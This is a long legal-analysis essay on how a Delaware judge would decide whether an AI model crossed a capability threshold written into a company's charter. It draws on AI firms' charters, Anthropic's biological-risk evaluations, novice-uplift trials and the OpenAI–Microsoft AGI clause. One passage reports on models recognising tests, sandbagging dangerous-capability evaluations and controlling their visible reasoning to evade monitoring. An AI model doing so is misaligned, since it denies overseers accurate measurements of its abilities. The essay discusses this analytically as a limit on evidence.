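# How a Delaware Court Would Decide Whether an AI Model Has Crossed a Dangerous-Capability Threshold in a Company's Charter

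## The question a Delaware judge would have to answer

A company's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, is the public document that creates the company. It binds the directors, who can change it only by a set procedure that normally includes a stockholder vote. Most charters deal with shares, votes and board seats. An AI company could also use its charter to promise to stop training any model that reaches a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a duty begins.

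Suppose a Delaware company has made this promise, and its newest model scores well on tests of biological knowledge. The board studies the results, concludes that the model falls short of the threshold, and lets training continue. A stockholder concludes from the same results that the model has crossed it, and sues. The case would go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about the internal affairs of companies incorporated in Delaware. One judge, probably with no background in biology or machine learning, would have to determine who is right, or decide that the charter gave that job to someone else.

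No published ruling appears to address this kind of clause. The nearest guidance comes from cases in which Delaware judges settled technical facts about drugs, robots and data, and from cases about who may settle a fact.

### A sample clause in three versions

The clause below is an invention, and no company appears to have adopted it.

> The Corporation shall suspend training of any model that has reached the Threshold.

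The Threshold is the ability to give substantial help to novices in making a biological weapon. The clause comes in three versions, which differ in who decides:

- Version A stops there, and is silent on who decides whether a model has reached the Threshold.
- Version B adds "as determined in good faith by the board".
- Version C adds "as determined by the Evaluator", where the Evaluator is a named outside body that tests AI models.

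Lawyers call the event or finding that brings a clause into operation its trigger. In version A the trigger is the model becoming able to do something, whether or not anyone has noticed, so the stockholder wins by proving what the model can do. In version B the trigger is the directors' good-faith determination. Good faith concerns their honesty and motives, so on a plain reading a judge could think the board wrong about the biology and still rule for the company. In version C the argument would start with what the Evaluator determined and whether it answered the question the charter gave it. (Section 102(d) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a charter provision depend on facts outside the charter.) If the company never gave the Evaluator access to the model, there may be no determination, and the company could argue that the duty to stop never began.

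A more cautious drafter might reverse the default: "The Corporation shall suspend training of any model unless the Threshold can be ruled out." This variant can be combined with any of the three versions. It changes how much the decision-maker has to know before training may continue, but not who the decision-maker is.

### How the judge finds a fact

In the Court of Chancery, a single judge sits without a jury, hears the witnesses, reads the documents and writes an opinion explaining what happened and how the law applies. Before trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. This stage would matter a good deal here because the company holds the model and most of the test records.

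The judge would have to decide what the clause means, which is a question of law, and whether what it describes has happened, which is a question of fact. Delaware judges read a charter much as they read a contract. They start with the ordinary meaning of its words and look further only if those words have more than one reasonable reading.

Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise using only the internet, and 20 of another 100 complete it using the internet and the model. Testers call this increase uplift. It can be described as a doubling or as ten percentage points, and whether either amounts to "substantial help" depends on what "substantial" means. Whether the internet is the right comparison is also a question of meaning, because "help" has to be measured against something. Whether other novices would show the same difference, and whether a harmless exercise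 is a good guide to work on a real weapon, are questions of fact. Applying a settled meaning of "substantial" to settled numbers is a mixed question of law and fact.

Whether a question is one of law or of fact affects how final the trial judge's answer is. On appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court interprets a charter for itself, but it leaves findings of fact alone unless they are clearly wrong. A company that lost on the science at trial would therefore be unlikely to get that finding reversed.

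A party usually has to prove a fact by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not. Judges seldom put percentages on their findings, but a judge who thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model had reached the Threshold would have to find that it had not, just as if the chance were 1 percent. Under version A, training could therefore lawfully continue despite a risk that most people would find alarming when it involves biological weapons.

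Delaware judges require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary one, before they order a party to perform a contract. A company might argue that the higher standard also applies to an order to suspend training. A stockholder who asked only for a declaration that the model had reached the Threshold would have a good case for the ordinary standard.

Whoever claims that the other side broke the rule normally has to prove it. Under version A, that is the stockholder, who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If nobody has run a good trial with novices, the stockholder has little evidence to offer, so a company that tested less would be safer in court than one that tested thoroughly.

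The variant wording would probably shift the burden of proof to the company. It requires training to stop unless the Threshold can be ruled out, and American courts generally expect the party relying on an exception to prove it. With no tests to cite, the company would fail. The judge would first have to decide what "ruled out" means. Suppose it means that the chance the model has crossed the Threshold is below one in twenty. The company would have to persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the evidence brings the chance below that figure. The model at 40 percent would fail and the model at 1 percent would pass, although version A treats the two alike. A drafter could avoid some of the argument over meaning by writing a figure into the charter, but the parties would then dispute how anyone could calculate it.

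Both sides would call expert witnesses. Unlike ordinary witnesses, who testify to what they saw or did, experts may give opinions based on specialized knowledge if they are qualified and used reliable methods. In a trial without a jury, the judge often hears disputed experts first and decides afterwards how much weight to give their testimony. The judge may prefer one side's expert, accept parts of each expert's testimony, or accept neither. An expert witness only advises the judge, whereas the Evaluator in version C would have a role under the charter itself.

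How closely the judge examines the board's conclusion depends on the standard of review. In de novo review, the court decides the question afresh, without deferring to the earlier decision. Under the business judgment rule, the court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest, and avoids second-guessing them. A board might receive two competent reports on its model, one reassuring and one not, and accept the reassuring one after a long debate. Under the business judgment rule, that decision stands unless the stockholder can rebut the presumption, whereas in de novo review the judge can accept the other report.

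The company would ask the court to apply the business judgment rule in all three versions. Its argument is weakest under version A, because directors have no discretion to disobey the charter. The company's best reply is that somebody has to apply the clause from day to day, and that the board runs the company.

### What the charters of OpenAI and Anthropic contain

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, both run their businesses through Delaware public benefit corporations. The directors of such a company must weigh the public purpose stated in its charter alongside the stockholders' financial interests. Both charters address safety, but neither is known to contain a capability trigger that obliges the company to stop training.

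OpenAI's commercial arm took this form in October 2025, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed. According to the memorandum, the commercial company's certificate requires the board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, also says the rule is in the certificate. Looking back a year later, Not For Private Gain (2026) called it the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had secured.

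The mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity does not specify a level of danger. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed every reference to safety from the mission statement in its tax filings. However, the memorandum ties the company to the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate, so the wording on the tax form would not control. The "OpenAI Charter", which the company has agreed to publish, would not control either. Despite its name, it is a statement of principles separate from the certificate.

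A judge who applied the mission-only rule would therefore ask what the directors had considered, and the model's abilities would come up only indirectly. The rule could still help a challenger under version B of the sample clause, which would require OpenAI's directors to determine in good faith whether a model had reached the Threshold. If the minutes showed the directors worrying about lost revenue, the challenger could argue that they had considered something the charter forbade. Under version A the rule would hardly matter, because neither the mission nor the revenue is evidence of what a model can do.

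The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit release. The committee has discretion over whether to use this power, and no test result obliges it to do so. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) include keeping the committee's chair off the commercial company's board. The memorandum covers halting releases but does not mention halting training, although the committee's oversight extends to model development. The committee's authority also comes from a 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board, backed by a contract between the two companies. Disputes under the memorandum would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, as the parties agreed, rather than to the Court of Chancery.

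Anthropic filed for a public offering on October 26, 2026. It closed the offering on November 20 after selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), so there are now many possible challengers. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public benefit in the certificate is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors must balance that purpose against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) likewise summarizes the charter as this one purpose.

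A duty to balance is hard to enforce through a finding of fact. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Delaware's statute also gives directors leeway, because a balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve the decision.

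Anthropic's other safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, which generally elects a majority of the directors. The closest thing to a capability clause in either company's charter is part of this arrangement. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the certificate as amended in September 2026, before the offering. That version of the certificate required Anthropic to notify the Trust before taking certain actions, including, in loops's paraphrase, transferring a "sufficiently capable model". Whether a given model was capable enough to count is the same sort of question as in version A, but here a yes required only a notice, and the company could go on training. loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the offering closed.

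Older accounts are consistent with this. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had helped design the Trust as outside counsel, also mentioned advance notice of certain key board actions. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* listed everything in the certificate then in force that was not standard corporate language: the public benefit sentence, the Trust's special shares and their protections, the make-up of the board, and the rules for amendment.

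The thresholds these companies do use are in their safety policies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reported that under OpenAI's policy an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Accounts of Anthropic differ. Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, and quoted a law school's AI program director who had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, read the filing as showing who can pause a release. Neither was writing about a duty to stop training. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators but will not slow the pace of frontier AI on its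 own.

A company can change a policy far more easily than its charter. To change the Trust's provisions in the certificate that AI Lab Watch examined, Anthropic needed three quarters of the board and, from November 2025, either 85 percent of the general voting power or separate majorities of three groups of stockholders. A charter could give a capability threshold similar protection, and a judge would then have to give the threshold a meaning that the company could not easily revise.

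## Evidence about a capability threshold: Anthropic's biological-risk findings

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons (CB-1) and a higher one for new weapons (CB-2). In September 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. These decisions affected the models' safeguards but did not require Anthropic to stop training. A judge applying the sample clause would still consider much the same evidence, and Anthropic has published a good deal of it.

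### The wording of the two thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, gives both definitions. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. A model reaches CB-1 when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

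To reach CB-2, a model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons "with potential for catastrophic harm". Anthropic gives the example of a well-resourced team that would normally have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A model that lets the team do without that specialist, from the weapon's design through its use, has reached CB-2.

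The Threshold in the sample clause is closest to CB-1. "Substantial help" and "significantly help" are about equally vague, but a science graduate is not quite a novice, so a model that could help only science graduates might reach CB-1 without reaching the Threshold.

Neither definition specifies who decides whether a model meets it, so both resemble version A. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is closer to version B, because a model meets it "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. This difference hardly matters in a company policy, since Anthropic makes all the determinations anyway, but it could matter a great deal in a charter. Judges tend to assume that drafters who use different words mean different things, so they might infer that the company had reserved the final decision for itself on AI research but not on biology.

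Anthropic has changed the wording of CB-2 once. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the definition used to focus on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic described the change to the present wording as a clarification. The two wordings can lead to different results for the same model. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it did not cross CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". If the threshold were about assistance, a challenger could argue that Anthropic had conceded that the model crossed it. Under the present wording, a model can assist a team a great deal and still not cross the threshold if it does not replace the specialist.

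A judge would also have to decide what counts as the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. A company could argue that Fable gives novices no substantial help because its safeguards block the dangerous requests. That argument is weak under a clause about training, because training produces the underlying model regardless of the safeguards added later.

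### The tests and the people who judged them

Anthropic uses automated tests, which score a model's answers to set tasks, and human tests, in which people work with the model and experts rate the results. It ran both on Mythos 5.1.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks in virology that are relevant to CB-1. Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 0.22. It did poorly on a test of whether a model can get around the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. It met all the criteria for one of ten targets, and Anthropic's lowest level of concern begins when a model meets them for all ten.

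The stockholder could point out that the model passed two of the three tests. The company could reply that 0.80 marks a score worth noticing but isn't part of the definition of CB-1. If a charter did make a score the trigger, the result could depend on the version of the testing software. Anthropic recently updated the software for its image questions, and the ranking of two older models reversed. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version and trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic considers such differences meaningless, but with a fixed cut-off at 0.57, each model would have been above the cut-off on one version and below it on the other.

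Anthropic described the CB-1 result for Mythos 5.1 differently in different parts of one document. In the summary, it judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Later, it wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having passed it. After the test scores, it concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. A stockholder suing under version A would quote the summary, because a company's own statements are good evidence against it, and the company would respond by quoting the other passages.

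Anthropic had little need to settle the matter, because it had already applied the safeguards that go with CB-1. It acknowledges that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards are in place. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 again said that the company would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. Under the sample clause, safeguards would not satisfy the duty to stop training, so somebody would have to determine whether a model had actually crossed the threshold.

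Mythos 5.1 did well on the automated tests for CB-2. In one, it had to predict and design biological sequences, a task that 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field had also attempted. Its average score was above the 75th percentile of those people, and one of its eight attempts beat the best of them at prediction. It also passed Anthropic's benchmark on a second prediction task. Anthropic regards these tests as necessary but not sufficient, and it relied largely on reports from people who had worked with the model when it decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

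Specialists tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could supply. No specialist gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

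Another exercise produced better evidence for a challenger. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, planned a defense against an invented crop disease. The specialists in plant disease did slightly better than the generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. CB-2 concerns whether a model can make up for a lack of scarce specialists, and in this exercise the generalists using the model did nearly as well as the specialists.

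Anthropic gave four main reasons for deciding that the model fell short. It rarely produced new ideas, it went along with weak plans until users challenged it, it sometimes misreported the conclusions of published research, and its laboratory plans could be impractical. Users needed expertise to catch many of these errors, which supports Anthropic's view that the team would still need its specialist. But the team might only need a competent specialist, and CB-2 concerns world-leading ones.

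For the two later models, Anthropic argued largely by comparison. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. The results for Mythos 5.2 were somewhat higher. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 did. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

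Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but disliked how Anthropic decided this. He said the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", and he wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses. He thought this upgrade was unlikely to have brought that step change, but he was not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch one in advance.

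A company defending its finding on Mythos 5.2 would want to cite a critic who agreed with it. His complaint about the missing number would help a challenger, who cannot easily prove that a model crossed a line whose position is unspecified. In an independent review of the finding on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that it depended on human-intensive evaluations. That would also matter in court, because another expert can rerun an automated test fairly cheaply but would need to assemble new panels of specialists to repeat these evaluations.

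Anthropic made each of these decisions itself. Outside evaluators contributed evidence, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined AI research ability rather than biology, but the terms of its work are relevant to version C. METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement, tested the model over 10 business days, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary. It also stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. If a charter named METR as the Evaluator and METR produced only a report like this, the company could argue, probably correctly, that the Evaluator had made no determination.

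### A randomized trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured uplift from mid-2025 AI models in a laboratory study of 153 people. They randomly assigned participants to work with the models or with only the internet. The groups had similar biology experience at the start, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of laboratory tasks that represented the practical side of working with viruses.

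Only nine people finished, 5.2 percent of the group with AI models and 6.6 percent of the group without. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

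These results do not rule out that the models helped. The interval includes a success rate a quarter lower and one more than twice as high. With so few people completing the core set, a trial of this size would usually miss a real doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6 percent to about 13 percent. But Hong and colleagues would almost certainly have seen a very large effect, such as the models enabling half of the novices to finish.

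Under version A, the trial would help the company because its main result points slightly against the stockholder. Under the "ruled out" variant, the company would have to rely on the same trial to exclude substantial help, which the trial cannot do if a doubling counts as substantial. In either case, the stockholder would object that the trial's models were more than a year older than Opus 5.5.

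*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published in the same month, reported a large effect on tasks done at a computer. Novices with AI models answered correctly over 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for novices with only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are odds ratios. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high, and an opposing lawyer would point out the difference to the judge. On one set of long virology tasks, however, the novices without AI scored slightly higher, at 0.58 to 0.53.

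Both studies could be right, because a novice may answer many more questions correctly with a model's help and still fail at lab work, which takes practice. The judge would have to decide whether "help in making a biological weapon" includes help that improves plans and designs, or only help that makes a person more likely to finish the weapon.

### Ways to attack the evidence

A poor score may mean only that the testers failed to get the best out of the model. Trying to do so is called elicitation, and Anthropic concedes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers. Its own tests had several such problems. Because safety training can make a model refuse, Anthropic ran some of the tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 from which it had removed that training. This version still refused occasionally. Anthropic also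 suspected that some of the weaknesses behind the CB-2 decision were more pronounced in this version than in the finished model, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, teams reported significant trouble with the product and its tools that did not necessarily reflect the model's ability.

Anthropic replies that the weaknesses were also visible in the finished version of Mythos 5.1. Better prompts and tools reduced them somewhat, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained after persistent effort. A company facing the sample clause could also argue that the Threshold is about help to novices, who are bad at elicitation, and that the model does not give them dangerous help if they cannot get it out of the model. But one skilled person could write instructions or build a tool for many novices to use. Whether the model's "ability" includes what it can do with such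 a tool depends on the charter's meaning, which a careful drafter would make explicit.

Every test in this field is also a proxy, because nobody can responsibly test whether novices can make a weapon by asking them to try. Proxies can err in both directions. Anthropic doubts that its DNA-screening test is a meaningful guide to whether a design would work, and plans to retire it. The automatic grading may reject valid approaches and accept designs that would fail. A 16-hour exercise may understate what a determined group could do in six months, or overstate it if the hard part comes after the planning. An expert witness would have to explain what the proxy results imply about the model's real capability, and the other side's expert would dispute that explanation.

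Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which is a newer difficulty. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute examined a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. When the institute tried newer Claude models, they attacked less and more often said that they were being tested. The drop in attacks may reflect better behavior or only better recognition of the test. The institute was studying conduct rather than ability, but a capability test would have the same problem if a model deliberately did worse on it, which researchers call sandbagging.

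Anthropic used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that the check depends on a model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning, and he expected this to stop working just when it mattered most. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. None of this is evidence that any model hid a biological ability, but it does make a low score less reassuring.

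### How much a test result proves

An example with invented numbers shows how much less. Suppose that before a test the judge puts the chance that the model has reached the Threshold at 30 percent. Suppose also that the test is positive for 80 percent of models that have reached the Threshold and 20 percent of models that have not.

Out of 100 models in this position, 30 would have reached the Threshold, and 24 of those would test positive. Of the 70 that had not reached it, 14 would also test positive. Only 24 of the 38 positive results would be correct, so a positive result raises the chance that a model has reached the Threshold from 30 percent to 63 percent. Six of the 62 negative results would be wrong, so a negative result lowers that chance to 10 percent.

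Now suppose that models underperform in tests, whether through poor elicitation or sandbagging, so that only 40 percent of those that have reached the Threshold test positive. Then 12 of the 26 positive results are correct (46 percent), and 18 of the 74 negative results are wrong (24 percent).

The last two columns of the table show how the two wordings apply to these figures if "ruled out" means a chance below one in ten.

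| Do models underperform? | Test result | Chance that the model has reached the Threshold | "Has reached" | "Unless it can be ruled out" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Positive | 63% | Stop | Stop |
| No | Negative | 10% (9.7% before rounding) | Continue | Continue |
| Yes | Positive | 46% | Continue | Stop |
| Yes | Negative | 24% | Continue | Stop |

The wording "has reached" requires a probability above 50 percent. Underperformance helps the company under that wording, because even a positive result no longer proves the stockholder's case. Under the other wording, it hurts the company, because the company can no longer rely on a negative result.

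If "ruled out" meant a chance below 5 percent, the company would have to stop in all four cases. It could run more tests, and a second negative result, independent of the first, would bring the 10 percent down to about 3 percent. With models that underperform, the company would need eight independent negative results in a row to get below 5 percent. It would be unlikely to get independent results, because whatever made the model underperform in one test would probably do so in the others.

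The outcome also depends on the starting figure. If the judge starts at 20 percent instead of 30, a positive result on the better test raises the chance to exactly 50 percent, and the stockholder loses. The company would argue for a low starting figure because the previous model fell short and the new one is only slightly better. The stockholder could answer that Anthropic already found the judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones, and that several slight improvements have followed.

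Anthropic has applied an "unless it can be ruled out" test. In 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the level of help with weapons that called for them, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model. A challenger who had to prove that Opus 4 had reached the threshold could not have won on that finding alone. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 as placing less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk. Overall risk depends on safeguards as well as ability, so an assessment of it would be less useful to a judge applying a capability clause.

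### OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI was similarly cautious when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, omitted that qualification in a post reported by Fortune (2026), calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". A stockholder suing over whether the model "has reached" the threshold would introduce that post early as evidence that it had.

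The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law, which, as Fortune noted, prohibits misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although Fortune reported that the company also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI pointed to the safety report released with the model, where it had said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

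In this part of the dispute, the parties disagreed about whether the duty had one condition or two. That is a question of law, and it did not depend on how well the model could hack. If the framework were a charter, a Delaware judge would give little weight to OpenAI's explanation of what it had intended, particularly since the explanation came out alongside the first model to which the duty might apply. If the judge nevertheless accepted OpenAI's reading, the parties would also need evidence about whether the model could work on its own for long enough to count as autonomous.

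## The OpenAI–Microsoft clause on artificial general intelligence, and Musk v. OpenAI

From 2019, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, one of its biggest investors, had separate rules for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. At first, Microsoft had rights only to technology that fell short of AGI, so a lot of money could depend on whether OpenAI had built it. Over the years, the companies changed the test for AGI and who would decide whether it was met, and no court appears to have interpreted any version of the clause. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, asked two courts to declare that GPT-4 was AGI, but neither did.

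The companies do not appear to have published the full agreements. The known terms come from the companies' announcements, press reports and court filings by Musk, who was not a party to the agreements.

### A definition and a profit figure

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), traces the clause to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, already defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and still does. It is not publicly known whether the 2019 contract used that definition.

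A judge applying the definition would first have to decide how to measure "most" work. Suppose a system outperforms people at all desk work but no manual work, and desk work accounts for 45 percent of working hours and 60 percent of wages. The system would be AGI if the judge counted wages but not if the judge counted hours. "Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average worker or the best one. After deciding what the terms mean, the judge would still need evidence about hundreds of occupations.

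OpenAI and its founders have also used other definitions of AGI. *The OpenAI Mission*, by co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems", which would include a system that needs detailed instructions at every step. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a definition that leaves out work. If a contract used "AGI" without defining it, each side could quote the definition that suited it.

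The OpenAI Charter also contains a trigger, which is closer to the sample clause than anything known from the Microsoft contract. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. As an example of when this would apply, the Charter describes a project that is more likely than not to succeed within two years. That test resembles the preponderance standard, but it applies to a forecast about another organization's research. A judge would have to find it more likely than not that, at the time, the other project was more likely than not to succeed. A Delaware judge would probably never have to make that finding, because the OpenAI Charter is not OpenAI's certificate of incorporation.

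In December 2024, the news site The Information reported a much more concrete test for the Microsoft contract. According to a summary of the report quoted by Willison, a 2023 agreement said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The figure is well sourced, since The Information relied on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, but the contract itself is undisclosed.

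A profit test would suit a court better in one respect, because Chancery judges often hear experts disagree about a company's future profits and have no similar experience with intelligence. They would still have to interpret "ability", because a system might be able to earn $100 billion before it had earned anything. Experts estimating what it could earn would make different assumptions about prices, costs and competitors.

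The bigger problem is that profit is a poor proxy for capability. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that only writes software, or build one that does nearly everything and lose money because its rivals have similar systems. A charter that used profit to measure biological danger would be fairly easy to apply but nearly useless, since a company might give its most dangerous model away.

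According to Musk's *Complaint* (2024), the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had to decide whether the test was met. The board had an interest in deciding that it was, because a finding of AGI would put OpenAI's best technology beyond Microsoft's reach. But Musk alleged that Microsoft had gained so much influence over the board by late 2023 that the directors would have every reason to keep putting off that finding.

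A court reviewing such a decision would therefore need evidence about which outcome was in the directors' interests at the time. This would be easier to establish under the sample clause. A finding that a model had reached the Threshold would stop the company's training, so the company would nearly always have a financial reason to avoid that finding.

### The expert panel

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The companies would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and would now include models built after AGI, so less depended on a finding of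 AGI than before.

The technology news site The Decoder, in *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, noted that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. The announcement also did not specify the panel's standard of review. To "verify" a declaration could mean checking that OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable, or it could mean that the panel decides for itself whether the system is AGI. If three of five panelists thought that a system was not AGI, but all five thought that OpenAI could reasonably believe it was, the panel would verify the declaration under the first reading and refuse under the second. The contract may settle which reading applies. Whether a court could reopen the panel's decision would depend on the kind of authority the contract gave the panel. Delaware judges have faced the same question about experts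 named in other contracts.

Under the announced terms, the panel had no role until OpenAI declared AGI. That was tolerable in the Microsoft contract because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration. In a charter that required the company to stop training, the same design would let it avoid the Evaluator by never making a declaration. A drafter using version C would do better to have the Evaluator test every new model, whatever the company thinks of it.

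The announcement describes the trigger in three ways. Microsoft keeps its exclusive rights "until Artificial General Intelligence". Certain limits on Microsoft's own AGI work apply "prior to AGI being declared". Revenue sharing lasts until the panel "verifies AGI". These correspond roughly to versions A, B and C of the sample clause. If the contract used the same three phrases, Microsoft could lose its exclusive rights before anyone had declared AGI, while revenue sharing continued. The contract may well be worded more carefully than the announcement, but a charter that mixed these wordings would make a dispute likely.

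The limits on Microsoft's own work were measured in computing power. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before a declaration that AGI had been reached, its models would be subject to thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. A judge could use Microsoft's computing records to determine whether it had crossed a threshold, and would probably need little expert testimony. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and an even rougher guide to whether it can help a novice make a weapon.

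In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said that they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. A party arguing that AGI had no settled meaning would quote these remarks, but they would carry little weight if the contract had its own definition, as it apparently did. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They did not disclose the definition or say whether it was still the reported profit test.

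### Payments without a capability test

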